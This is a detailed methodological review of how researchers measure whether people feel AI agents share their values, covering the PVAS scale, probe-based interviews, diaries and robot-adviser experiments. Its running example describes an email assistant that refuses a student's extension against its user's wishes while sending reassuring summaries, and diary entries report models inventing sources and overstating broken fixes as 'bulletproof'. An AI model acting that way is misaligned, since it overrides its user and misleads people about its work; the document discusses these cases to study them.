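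Hegemann and colleagues report that manifestation was more strongly related to trust throughout, but their ratios show this for only two of the six parts of the trust questionnaire, reliability and predictability. Understanding had the higher ratio for the other four, including what people think of the developers' intentions (.577 against .475). This pattern makes sense and counts in favour of the scale, because how well an agent does things bears on manifestation, and whether somebody means well bears on feeling understood.

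Hegemann and colleagues left the most closely related scale out of the comparison. Liang and Banks developed that scale in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* to measure whether people feel that they and an AI share an understanding of a situation, and three of the eight understanding items come from it. If the PVAS fails a test of distinctness, it will most likely be against this scale.

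### The car, the travel agent and the sample size

A scale should also give different scores to agents that differ in the relevant way. Hegemann and colleagues tested this with two pairs of vignettes and 658 people, each of whom judged one version. In the first pair, a self-driving car turns left across oncoming traffic, either cutting in riskily or waiting until the other cars have stopped. In the second, a chatbot asked to plan a budget trip to London either plans it properly or picks London, Ontario, and ignores the budget.

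Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so a d of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

| Pair | Value manifestation | Value understanding | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful or risky car | .806 | .238 | .644 |
| Right or wrong London | .956 | .453 | .833 |

The vignettes varied what the agents did, so it makes sense that manifestation changed most. For anyone planning a study, the difference between .806 and .238 has a large practical consequence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

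people per group = 15.7 / d²

This comes to about 25 people per group for d = .806 and about 277 for d = .238. A team that recruits 25 per group because the scale has shown large effects would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the change in understanding, and might wrongly conclude that a new explanation feature had no effect on understanding.

Even 25 people per group is probably too few for most product work, because two candidate versions of an email assistant will rarely differ as much as the reckless and prudent cars in the vignettes. If the expected difference is half as large, around .4, the study needs about 100 people per group.

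### Scoring the answers

Respondents answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All five manifestation items describe something going wrong, so the researcher first reverses them by subtracting each answer from 6. Each factor score is the mean of its items, and the overall score is the mean of the two factor scores:

PVAS = (understanding + manifestation) / 2

Averaging the two factors, rather than all 13 items, stops the eight understanding items from outweighing the five manifestation items.

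The short form has three items per factor. Suppose the email user fills it in after a week away, having read the assistant's cheerful summaries but not the sent folder:

| Item | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant prefers a different outcome than I do in this context | 2 | 4 |
| I reject the assistant's preferred action | 1 | 5 |
| The assistant led me away from what I wanted | 2 | 4 |
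| The assistant understands how its actions affect me | 3 | 3 |
| The assistant understands the world around us | 2 | 2 |
| The assistant knows why I prefer a certain action | 3 | 3 |

The manifestation score is (4 + 5 + 4)/3 = 4.33, the understanding score is (3 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.67, and the overall score is 3.5. Nobody has published norms for the scale, so 3.5 can't be judged good or bad on its own. It is useful when compared with another assistant's score, or with the same assistant's score a month later.

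Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting the factor scores as well as the total, because differences between the factor scores may suggest what to fix. They take high manifestation with low understanding to mean that the agent behaves acceptably but doesn't show that it has recognized what matters, so the designers should work on how it communicates. That would be bad advice here, because the user gave the assistant 4.33 without having seen the refusal to the student, and explaining its reasoning better would not change that refusal.

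Overall scores on the short and long forms correlate at .960. The short form is less reliable than the long one, at .843 for manifestation and .794 for understanding, and it did not detect the difference in understanding between the two cars (d = .200, p = .076). Hegemann and colleagues note that they evaluated the short form on the same data they used to build it. The short form has seven fewer items, which saves perhaps a minute, so it makes sense for people who answer repeatedly during a working day but rarely otherwise.

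### One factor is worded negatively and the other positively

Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were all English speakers from the US and UK and judged vignettes, and that the short form needs independent testing. They do not mention that every manifestation item is negative ("led me away from what I wanted") and every understanding item is positive ("understands how its actions affect me"). This may be a more serious problem, because the two factors might partly reflect how people respond to negative and positive sentences.

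Scale developers mix positively and negatively worded items because some respondents agree with whatever they read. According to *How does item wording affect participants' responses in Likert scale?*, the change of direction is meant to make people answer more carefully. But mixing the items can also create factors unrelated to the subject. *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* gives three reasons why people answer the two kinds inconsistently: they don't pay attention, they tend to agree (or disagree) regardless of content, or they have trouble working out which answer expresses their view. In *How Does the Valence of Wording Affect Features of a Scale?*, a study of burnout among students, negative wording distorted the answers more than positive wording did.

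Researchers have argued for years over whether the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which has both positively and negatively worded items, measures one thing or two. *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error* describes the three competing models: a single trait, two correlated factors (one for each kind of wording), and a single trait with the wording effects treated as a nuisance. *Wording Effects and the Factor Structure*, a study of an anxiety and depression questionnaire among HIV patients in South Africa, found that a model of the third kind can do well. A single factor fitted the answers significantly better once the researchers added a second factor for negative wording alone.

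The closest parallel to the PVAS is a questionnaire on trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which has seven positive items and five negative ones. Its developers took it to measure one thing. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated vehicle that behaved in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way, and found that a single factor fitted the answers poorly (a comparative fit index of .887). Two factors, one for the positive items and one for the negative, fitted better (.952). The researchers interpret these factors as trust and distrust, and advise against reversing the negative items or combining all the items into a single score. They concede that the wording could explain the split, but argue that theory independently supports treating distrust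 as more than a lack of trust.

The PVAS has less of that kind of support. There is a good theoretical reason to separate understanding from action, but none to measure understanding only with praise and action only with complaints. Because all 13 items follow this pattern, no analysis of those items alone can separate the effect of wording from the effect of content.

The selection of items may have made this worse. If the second factor in the original pool partly reflected negative wording, a rule that discards items loading on both factors would favour the items that show the wording effect most purely. The one positive manifestation item that survived this rule, "I can influence [this system/agent]'s decision-making process and outcomes", loaded only .27 in the second sample and was dropped. But it may also have loaded weakly because it is about control, and people who watch a film of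 a car have no control over the car.

There is also good evidence that the two factors differ in content. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the agent's behaviour affected the trust and distrust scores about equally, explaining 45% of the variation in one and 41% in the other. In the PVAS data, the risky car changed manifestation scores more than three times as much as understanding scores. If the PVAS factors differed only in wording, they should have moved together, as the trust and distrust scores did. The two factors are probably real, with wording exaggerating the distance between them.

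This matters most for the gap between the scores. A respondent who agrees mildly with every item answers 4 throughout. Their understanding score is 4, their manifestation score is 6 − 4 = 2, and their overall score is 3. The tendency to agree cancels out of the overall score, as mixed wording is meant to ensure, but it produces the whole two-point gap between the other two. This respondent looks like someone who feels understood but badly served. According to Hegemann and colleagues, that profile suggests an agent that lacks the ability or the permission to act on what it understands, so a designer might give the agent more permissions when the respondent had only tended to agree with every item.

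For now, it seems reasonable to rely on the overall score more than on the gap, and to compare gaps only between groups who saw different agents, since people who agree with everything should be about equally common in each group. A research team could also settle the question with little extra work by adding a few positively worded manifestation items ("The outcome matched what I wanted") and a few negatively worded understanding items ("The agent has no idea how its actions affect me"). The team could then check whether the new items group with items on the same topic or with items worded in the same direction.

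### Errors of competence

The travel agent that picked London, Ontario, made a factual mistake, and it may have done so while sharing all of the traveller's priorities. Ignoring the budget is closer to a failure of values, but the vignette combines the two errors, so we can't tell from the large effect (.956) which one people were reacting to. The car example is ambiguous too, since the car could have cut across traffic because it ranks speed above safety or because it misjudged the gap.

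The items have the same ambiguity. Suppose the email assistant had granted the student's extension, as the user would have wanted, but sent the letter to the wrong student. The user could truthfully answer that the outcome didn't match their aim, just as they could after the refusal. Manifestation scores would be low in both cases, even though preventing the misdirected letter requires a better address book and preventing the refusal requires a better account of what the user cares about.

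This probably also explains some of the overlap with trust. The aligned agents in the validation vignettes were also the competent ones, so any measure of alignment was bound to correlate with a measure of competence. The .759 correlation might be lower among agents whose skill and priorities vary independently. The care robot from the first study is a better test case because it does its job skilfully but serves somebody else's goals. Hegemann and colleagues used it to select items but not in the paired comparisons. So far, there is good evidence that the PVAS detects agents that get things wrong, but much less that it detects capable agents with the wrong priorities, the kind that motivated the scale.

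### Who can answer the items

The participants had not interacted with the agents they judged. They rated how disappointed they were with the way an agent had interpreted "my input", although they had given it none, so they had to imagine being the passenger or the traveller. Real users have more at stake and see an agent make more than one decision.

The items are also worded for people who use the agent. Emma can say whether her robot led her away from what she wanted. The student who received the refusal would struggle with some of the items, and the neighbour whom Emma asks to buy the drink could answer almost none. Researchers who want to know how an agent seems to such people need to adapt the items and then recheck the reliability and factor structure, since a changed item may measure something different. Translations need the same checks, because Hegemann and colleagues tested the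 PVAS only in English.

### Choosing between the PVAS and its neighbours

Several other questionnaires measure things close to perceived alignment, and for some studies they are the better choice.

Liang and Banks's scale fits studies of conversation or joint work in which the main danger is that the person and the AI misunderstand each other. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) sums up its subject as whether users feel that they and the AI are on the same page. An assistant can agree with its user about the facts, including how serious the family emergency is, and still send the refusal. So the scale doesn't suit a study of whether an assistant acts on the right priorities.

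Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire suits researchers who want to know whether people will rely on a system. It has 19 items in six parts, including reliability, predictability and the intentions of the developers. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert review of how Körber made the questionnaire, notes that he added two items after the analysis and marks the follow-up test of the factor structure as missing. Körber's questionnaire is not the one that Scharowski and colleagues tested, despite the similar name.

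The Human-AI Companion Alignment scale (HACA), by Liu and colleagues, is the only one of these with "alignment" in its name. According to Hegemann and colleagues, it covers whether a companion agrees with the user's opinions, responds to their emotions and communicates in a similar style. These are reasonable criteria for a companion but doubtful ones for an agent with work to do. A care robot that agreed with all of Emma's opinions would score well on agreement, whatever it did about the drink. Hegemann and colleagues add that nobody has established whether the scale works outside companionship.

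Researchers cannot tell from the product alone whether someone uses an AI as a companion. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), which develops another scale for such relationships, surveyed 467 people about their AI companions. Three quarters of the companions ran on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. When asked about the companion's main role, 41% of participants named a close relationship such as friend or partner, 31% a supportive one such as adviser or therapist, and only 9% a functional one such as assistant. Researchers studying a general chatbot should therefore find out what role it plays for each participant before choosing between HACA and the PVAS.

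For agents that work alongside people, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two scales. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how people rate the AI as a partner in a single joint task, and the Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team that builds up over many tasks. Both also have a version for human partners, so a researcher can compare an AI colleague with a human one, which the PVAS does not allow. The scales are poorly suited to cases where the person only delegates, as the email user does, because there is no joint work to rate.

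The PVAS fits best when an agent makes choices on someone's behalf and the researcher wants to compare versions of it or follow one version over time. Including the reliability and competence items from Körber's questionnaire helps the researcher interpret changes in the scores. If a new version raises both manifestation and perceived competence, the simplest explanation is that it makes fewer mistakes. If manifestation rises while perceived competence stays the same, the researcher has better reason to think that people noticed a change in the agent's priorities.

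## Using interviews, diaries and probes to learn why people feel understood or not

The email user gave the assistant 2.67 out of 5 for value understanding, but a designer can't learn why from the score. The assistant may have seemed to pick the wrong value or give the right value the wrong weight, or it may have written in a tone the user would never use. Each cause needs a different fix, and adding questionnaire items helps only once somebody knows which causes to ask about. For a similar reason, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* argues that researchers should ask how an encounter with an AI felt as well as how well the AI performed.

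People find it hard to say in the abstract whether an assistant understands them. If a researcher asks them directly, they will probably answer something like "mostly". They will have more to say if the researcher shows them a specific guess the assistant has made, such as that they care little about nature. Researchers call an artefact used this way a probe.

### A month of chat, a questionnaire and three probes

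Yun, Su and Wang built the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), an interview based on such probes, and tried it out in *AI and My Values*. To use it, a researcher needs a record of a person's interactions with an AI, a baseline measure of their values that doesn't come from the AI, and artefacts that show how an AI interpreted the record. The artefacts cover an AI's ability to extract values from what the person said, embody those values by answering as the person would, and explain the reasons for each inference.

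Twenty people chatted with a chatbot called Day. They were asked to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more, and 18 did. Day's instructions, which did not mention values, were to behave like a good friend, bring up new topics and never identify itself as an AI, so that people would talk about their days instead of describing themselves. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days and chatted for 3.3 hours, compared with the 40-minute minimum. For the baseline, they filled in the PVQ-RR, the 57-item values survey, with instructions to answer as they are, not as they would like to be. They also each wrote three questions they would ask to find out whether someone could be a friend.

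The interview came last. The paper gives the interview's length as two hours in some places and 90 minutes in others, possibly because 19 of the 20 participants also did a 30-minute interview for a companion study.

The first probe was a map of the topics the participant had talked about. A model picked out about 110 topics per person from the chat log, sorted them under six headings such as work and people, and coloured each one by how positively the participant had spoken about it. Clicking a topic showed the model's reasoning and the messages behind it. Participants explored the map for five minutes. The interviewer then asked about whatever had struck them, and how they would feel if an employer or a relative saw the map. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate. It also made some of them uneasy, and one said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in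 the background.

For the second probe, participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6. Two of the questions were the same for everyone, and the other three were the participant's own friendship questions. A model wrote all four answers, each in a different persona. One persona was based on the chat history, one on only the participant's 19 PVQ-RR scores, one on random scores, and one on instructions to be the participant's opposite.

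| Persona | Question on wealth | Question on community and freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From chat history | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| From PVQ-RR scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| From random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Yun, Su and Wang convert these ratings to percentages, which gives the chat persona 77% overall. This is less impressive than it looks, because the random persona got 51% for being agreeable and vague. More surprisingly, the chat persona, built from a month of conversation, scored only slightly higher than the one built from 19 numbers (by 0.21 points on participants' own questions, with standard deviations of about 1.2).

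Even that lead may have more to do with style than with values, because the chat persona had seen how participants write. One participant recognized his habit of starting sentences with filler words, and another was struck that the persona had caught his tone. The rating deliberately combined an answer's content and style, because people in the pilot tests had judged the two together. But a participant can believe an answer and still "never say it that way". Separate ratings for "I agree with this" and "I would put it this way" would distinguish the two, but would require 20 more answers.

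### How close the AI came to people's own answers

For the third probe, a model filled in the PVQ-RR as if it were the participant, using only the chat log. The participant then saw pairs of unlabeled charts and picked the one in each pair that represented them better. In the most important pair, one chart came from the participant's own answers and the other from the model's. Fifteen participants chose their own chart and five chose the model's. The interviewer revealed which was which only after the participant had chosen, and then showed them the model's reasoning for all 57 items.

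The model's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and fell within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two random answers on a six-point scale would fall within one point of each other 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs). Real answers also cluster, because nearly everyone endorses certain values. A model that answered 5 for everyone on those items would do well without any information about the participants.

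A better guide is quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that penalizes big misses more than small ones. It ranged from .48 for humility to .01 for self-direction in thought, and averaged about .25 over the 19 values. On self-direction in thought, the model's predictions were within one point 75% of the time, yet they hardly distinguished one participant from another. The questionnaire is partly responsible, since participants' own three answers on that value were barely consistent with each other (an alpha of .18).

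The model's scores and the participants' had a rank correlation of about .58 at the level of whole values. Here, too, part of the agreement could come from knowing what people in general care about, such as that most of them put looking after friends above being rich. A useful check would be to see how well the average participant's profile predicts each individual's, but the paper reports no such comparison. (Its percentages also fit 63 answers per value, which would be 21 people and not 20, though this is too small a difference to matter.)

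By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, and seven agreed that AI systems can have them. Some of the 13 may have thought so before the study began. Participants' views shifted most on whether chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings (d = 0.51), and a quarter of the group moved to "strongly agree". The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of that shift came from the probes and how much from a month of friendly conversation.

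### What the AI got wrong and what people minded

The model tended to score self-direction too high and tradition and power too low. The interviews give a better idea of how it went wrong, because participants could read the evidence behind each score and object to it.

| Item | AI's score | Own score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure and stable country | 2 | 5 | The subject never came up in the chats |
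| Caring for nature | 2 | 6 | The model saw no link with his talk of meditation |
| Being wealthy | 2 | 5 | The model cited a good, cheap kebab |
| Never being shamed | 6 | 3 | The model took private embarrassment for worry about reputation |
| Making people do what he wants | 5 | 2 | The model took his teasing of the chatbot for a wish to control people |

Several of these errors come from assuming that people don't care about what they don't mention. Yun, Su and Wang suspect that the lean towards independence comes from the models' training data. It may also come from the conversations, since friends who chat about their week reveal a lot about their choices and plans but little about whether they obey the law when nobody is watching. A user's mailbox would have a different imbalance, with plenty about work and almost nothing about family.

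Participants cared a great deal about how strongly the model thought they held each value. One law applicant was impressed that the model had inferred his concern for national stability from his strategy games and his reading, and more impressed that it gave him a 5 instead of a 6, because he had mixed feelings about patriotism. Another participant called an answer a good try but said he would not have given a 6. The email assistant made the same kind of mistake when it gave consistency too much weight. A designer who knew only the low score might have looked for a missing value instead of one with too much weight.

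Specific evidence helped when it was relevant. Mentioning national parks and a fear of heights made one answer "feel personal" to the woman who read it, but mentioning a kebab seemed forced.

Two of the five people who preferred the AI's chart did so because their own baseline answers were unreliable, rather than because the AI knew them better than they knew themselves. A trade marketer realized that she had misread some questions about leadership. A Korean marketing consultant thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would be more opinionated if she answered again. People who preferred their own chart often pointed out that Day had seen only a small part of them.

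Yun, Su and Wang recruited participants in their twenties, with a mean age of 23, through personal and professional networks. The participants came from 15 cultural backgrounds, but many were students or just starting careers, and probably few held strongly traditional values. The study used only one model for each task: Claude Sonnet 4 chatted with participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the questionnaire and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the personas. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, might infer less from mundane details such as what someone had for lunch, but they would still have no evidence about subjects that never came up in the chats.

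### When the explanation changes the person's mind

A doctoral student gave himself a 5 for valuing a secure and stable country, but the model gave him a 2, reasoning that he didn't really think about it. When he read this, he agreed: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But the only new evidence was that he hadn't brought up national security with a chatbot that asked about his day.

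The trade marketer also came to accept the AI's answers, after discovering her misreading. She seems to have corrected a mistake, while he seems to have given in to a fluent argument, but a researcher who counts changed minds would record both cases the same way.

Yun, Su and Wang give the name "weaponized empathy" to the wider danger that a system will use its apparent understanding to steer people or get information out of them. A system can reflect someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. Letting people read the system's reasoning is only a partial defence, because participants could read all of it but had no way to check whose interests it served.

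How much the AI's explanations could have biased each result depends on when it was measured. Participants filled in the PVQ-RR before the interview and chose between the charts before they saw the item-by-item reasoning, so the reasoning can't have produced the .58 correlation or the five votes for the AI's chart. It may well have added to the 13, because the closing survey came afterwards. Earlier material could still have influenced the choice between charts. By then, participants had spent most of an hour with the topic map, which had its own explanations, and with the personas, whose identities they had just learned. Someone who had come to see themselves as the map showed them could then recognize the same picture in the AI's chart. Yun, Su and Wang acknowledge that rich explanations may have inflated people's acceptance of the AI's account.

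### Keeping the person's own account separate

VAPT records a baseline first and hides the labels, and both are good protections. A researcher could extend them by asking participants, before showing them anything, to say in their own words what matters to them and how much. The researcher would keep that recording as the person's own account and note any later change of mind separately, with the reason the person gives.

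The baseline should also come before the first chat, because a month of Day's remarks about people's characters could change how they fill in a questionnaire about their values. Day told one person, for instance, that they had become so good at reading what others wanted that they had lost touch with their own preferences.

None of this measures how persuasive the explanations are. To measure that, a researcher could have the model write equally fluent explanations for wrong scores. Each participant might read explanations for ten items, five for the score the model actually inferred and five for a score two points away from it. If people move towards the false scores nearly as often as towards the real ones, their agreement shows little more than that the explanations are well written. The researcher would need to tell participants afterwards which explanations were false. Repeating those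 items two weeks later, without showing the AI's explanations, would also help. People who had corrected a misreading should give the corrected answer again, while those who had merely deferred to the AI will probably move back towards their original answer.

The companion study separated impressions in another way, using a staged reveal. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* reports that participants first marked the moments that stood out in their own chats, then read excerpts from other people's, and only then saw the profiles, memories and goals that had guided Day. The interviewer asked for reactions at each step, so the researchers could tell which impressions came from the conversation and which from the reveal. All the participants changed their view of Day after the last step, but they went on talking about what Day "wanted". An explanation does not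 simply replace an earlier impression, so it's worth recording people's impressions both before and after it.

### Misalignment diaries

In VAPT, people look back at a month of conversation in one sitting, whereas with a diary they can record a problem when it happens. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers kept a diary for two weeks while they used language models in their work. The instructions defined misalignment as any moment when the AI's response did not fit what made sense, felt right or seemed important. In each entry, the researchers described what they were trying to do and why, how the response differed from what they expected, what they did about it, and how it turned out.

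The diarists then met in groups of three for workshops of about three hours. Each person presented two entries, and the group discussed what had happened, then why it mattered, then which value was at stake. Arzberger and colleagues gave no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers. Each group chose one kind of misalignment, restated it as a goal, picked images that captured how the improved interaction would feel, and sketched an interface to match.

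Most entries described ordinary failures. The models invented sources, misquoted people and described broken code fixes as "bulletproof". One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. The most serious entry came from someone who had asked for advice on protecting distressed research participants. The model suggested that her study would fall short of its own approach unless it involved people in the middle of a mental health crisis. A few participants had little or nothing to complain about.

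Invented sources look like errors of competence, which the PVAS can't distinguish from errors of priority. The diaries can't distinguish them at first either, but asking why the error mattered helps. These researchers cared about more than the lost time because a false citation threatened the integrity of their work. One of them could be quite happy with a slower model that flags uncertain answers.

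The diarists differed widely in how much they wanted to help correct the AI. To correct it, they had mostly reworded their prompts, once in anger, and one had no interest in learning to write better prompts. In the workshops, some people wanted to adjust the model's behaviour, while others mainly wanted to understand where its answers came from so that they could judge them. One group wanted shared norms about when to use AI at all. Several people saw not using the model as a proper response to misalignment, especially where vulnerable people were involved. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that taking part should be optional and that it does not relieve developers of responsibility for harm.

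The workshop format probably made participants look keener than they were. They had to phrase their goal in terms of what the user does and design controls for it, so nearly all of them gave the user a role. Even so, many kept returning to what the system should do, and they struggled to identify a value from a bad answer and to turn a value into a usable control. The sample was also small, academic and drawn from personal networks.

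Using a diary to study an agent has a further problem, because people can record only what they notice. The email user would have written nothing about the refusal until they opened the sent folder. A researcher could send the user a few of the assistant's replies, chosen at random, each evening and ask for an entry on any that seem wrong. That would also show how many replies were fine, which a diary of complaints would not. The student would need a separate way to report a bad reply, since only the user receives the diary.

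### Survey answers without the experience

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 112 people in seven countries about how far AI assistants should align with each of 56 values in a described situation, such as an AI assisting with a healthcare decision. Participants did not report on an AI they had used. The study put the same values to five language models, with eight differently worded prompts for each, and compared the average answers of people and models. People often endorsed national security, for example, but the models largely rejected it.

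The best match between a model and the people was an F1 score of .529. Shen and colleagues reduced every answer to agree or disagree and coded disagreement as 1, so F1, as usually defined, measures how well the two sides' rejections overlap, not the share of values they agree on. If people and a model each reject ten of the 56 values, with five in common, the F1 score is .5, although they agree on 46 values, or 82%. The averages also come from small samples, since 112 people spread over 28 combinations of country and situation is about four for each.

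The larger limitation is that a model's survey answers don't show how it will behave. A model can agree that assistants should be honest and then invent a citation, and a person who finds the invented citation will record it in their diary. A person's view of what AI should uphold also doesn't show whether a particular assistant made them feel understood. The method is inexpensive and covers many values at once, so it could help a team choose which situations to raise in interviews. A gap like the one over national security is a reason to ask people what they had in mind. One VAPT participant, for example, hesitated over "secure and stable" because she thought it might make her sound like a Republican.

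## Running experiments in which the agent's values are varied

Interviews might suggest that the email user gave the assistant a low score because it put too much weight on consistency. To test this, a researcher has to change that weight, keep everything else about the assistant the same, and see whether the score changes.

In these experiments, participants use versions of an agent whose priorities match their own to different degrees. The versions should be equally competent, with the same information, equally good writing and equally few mistakes. The researcher records ratings (for example, from the PVAS or a trust slider), reliance (such as whether people follow the agent's advice or send its drafts unread) and results, judged by each participant's own priorities. All three are worth recording because a change in the agent's priorities can affect one without affecting the others.

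### A robot adviser that weighs health against time

Much of the research on aligning robots with people assumes that alignment helps them work together. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 24 students, who played a soldier in a computer game.

In each mission, the student had 25 minutes to search 40 sites for gunmen. A drone reported how likely a threat was at the next site, and a robot adviser recommended either using an armoured robot for protection or going in without it. The armoured robot took about 15 seconds to deploy. If the student went in without it and there was a gunman inside, they lost 5 points of health. There was a gunman at 23 of the sites. The student made the final choice and then rated their trust in the adviser.

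The adviser's priorities consisted of two weights that add up to 1, one for health and one for time. Bhat and colleagues call these values, though they are priorities between two goals in a single task. Each student completed three missions, each with a different adviser:

- The non-learning robot assumed that the student's weights were the same as its own.
- The learning-only robot estimated the student's weights from their choices and used them to predict the student's reactions, but it based its advice on its own fixed weights.
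- The adapting robot estimated the student's weights and adopted them.

The students did not know which adviser they had, and Bhat and colleagues balanced the order of the three.

| Measure (average) | Non-learning | Learning-only | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | .42 | .45 | .65 |
| Trust questionnaire afterwards (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreements with the advice (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
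| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Task performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The robots differed significantly on every measure except task performance. Learning a student's priorities without acting on them made almost no difference, which makes sense because the students saw only the robot's advice. Testing whether people also value being understood would require a robot that tells them what it has learned.

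The number of agreements may mostly measure how often the advice matched what students would have done anyway, rather than how much they relied on it. Bhat and colleagues think that students chose in much the same way in all three missions because the drone's report usually gave them enough information to decide. The adapting robot learned to recommend those choices, so agreement would rise even if nobody relied on it more. A researcher could measure reliance better by asking people to choose before they see the advice, then counting how often they switch to match it.

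Bhat and colleagues scored performance by combining the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by each student's stated preference. They describe objective performance as the same with all three robots, but 24 students are too few to establish that. Students scored 5.7 points higher with the adapting robot than with the non-learning robot, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If a student's scores in two missions correlate at about .5, a study of this size would detect such a difference only about one time in three. The students also made the final decision at every site, so they could reject bad advice before it did any damage. Misalignment could affect results much more when an agent acts without approval.

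### How the robot learned a student's priorities

The robot learned the students' priorities only from their choices, though robots can also learn priorities from comparisons or spoken corrections. It started with a probability for each possible health weight. After each choice, it applied Bayes' rule by multiplying each weight's probability by the probability that someone with that health weight would make that choice, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

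To calculate the probability of a choice, Bhat and colleagues assume that people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust, *t*. Otherwise, people choose for themselves and usually pick the option with the lower expected cost. If *q* is the probability that someone with a given weight would choose protection on their own, then

probability of using protection on advice = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

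probability of using protection against advice = (1 − *t*) × *q*

The value of *q* depends on how much expected cost protection saves:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*κ* × saving))

The rationality coefficient, *κ*, is 0 for someone who chooses at random and grows as people pick the better option more reliably.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a student's health weight being .8 or .3. The chance of a threat is .6, trust is .5 and *κ* is 1. The penalty for meeting a gunman without protection is 10 times the health weight, and the penalty for using protection is 10 times the time weight.

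| | Health weight .8 | Health weight .3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with protection | .2 × 10 = 2 | .7 × 10 = 7 |
| Expected cost without protection | .8 × .6 × 10 = 4.8 | .3 × .6 × 10 = 1.8 |
| *q* | .943 | .005 |
| Probability of using protection against advice | .5 × .943 = .471 | .5 × .005 = .003 |
| Probability of using protection on advice | .5 + .471 = .971 | .5 + .003 = .503 |

If the student uses protection when the robot advises against it, the robot's belief in the .8 weight rises from .5 to .471 / (.471 + .003), or about .99. If the student uses protection when the robot recommends it, the belief rises only to .971 / (.971 + .503), or about .66, because the student might just trust the robot.

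The robot estimates the student's weight as the average of its belief. Before the choice, the average is .55, and a robot that used this weight and considered only the current site would advise going in unprotected. After the student uses protection against the robot's advice, the average is about .80, and the robot would recommend protection at the next similar site.

The robot learns even less from compliance when trust is high. At a trust of .9, using protection when the robot advises it raises the belief only to .52, while using protection against the robot's advice still raises the belief to .99. The robot therefore learns the least from people with high trust in it, even if it has their priorities wrong. An email assistant that learned this way would have the same trouble with a user who approves its drafts without reading them.

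The jump to .99 after one choice also depends on the assumptions. If *κ* is .2 instead of 1, the same act of defiance raises the belief only to .71, because people with either weight often choose the worse option. The model also leaves out some reasons for defiance, such as a student thinking the drone has underestimated the threat. The robot would interpret that defiance as a sign that the student cares a great deal about health.

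Students have a similar problem when they judge the robot. With these penalties, if the chance of a threat is .9, a robot that weights health and time equally has an expected loss of 4.5 for going in unprotected and 5 for using protection. It would therefore advise going in unprotected even though a gunman is almost certainly inside. The fixed robots in the study with students may have given less extreme advice, but a student who hears advice like this can't tell whether the robot gives little weight to injury or can't interpret the drone's report. The trust ratings don't distinguish these explanations, so separate questions about the robot's skill and its priorities would have helped.

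### When misalignment costs little trust

Before the study with students, Bhat and colleagues simulated missions with many combinations of human and robot weights. The simulated person's trust fell if the weights differed a lot and threats were common, but even a badly matched robot usually kept that trust when threats were rare.

People could also lose trust in an aligned robot. When both the robot and the person were extremely cautious, trust was generally low, because the robot planned for possible threats but the person judged it by actual outcomes. For example, if such a robot recommends protection at every site and 30% of the sites have gunmen, the person sees only wasted time at the other 70%.

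These results follow partly from the model's assumptions, because Bhat and colleagues programmed trust to rise whenever the advice turned out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the person's own weights. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) provides even less evidence about users. It found that language-model agents with similar values rated each other as more trustworthy, but no people took part.

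The students faced gunmen at more than half of the sites, so their results don't test the prediction about low risk. The prediction is still a useful warning when planning an experiment. If two versions of an agent give different advice at only four of 40 sites, participants have few chances to notice the difference in priorities, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Something like this probably happened in a larger study. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports on 54 students, but 24 of them are the students already described, so it is not an independent replication. The other 30 used robots that started from a better estimate of their priorities, which the researchers had calculated from earlier participants at the same university. Average trust was almost the same with the non-learning,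 learning-only and adapting robots (.73, .71 and .72), and so was the average number of agreements (36.0, 35.3 and 36.0).

The students were less willing to rely on the adapting robot than on the non-learning one (3.70 versus 4.34 out of 7). Bhat and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that the adapting robot may have seemed less predictable. They conclude that personalized alignment helps only when designers lack a good starting estimate. That conclusion depends on how much people's values vary. Most of these students put health first, so one estimate suited nearly everyone, but an average would have suited nobody if half of them had put time first.

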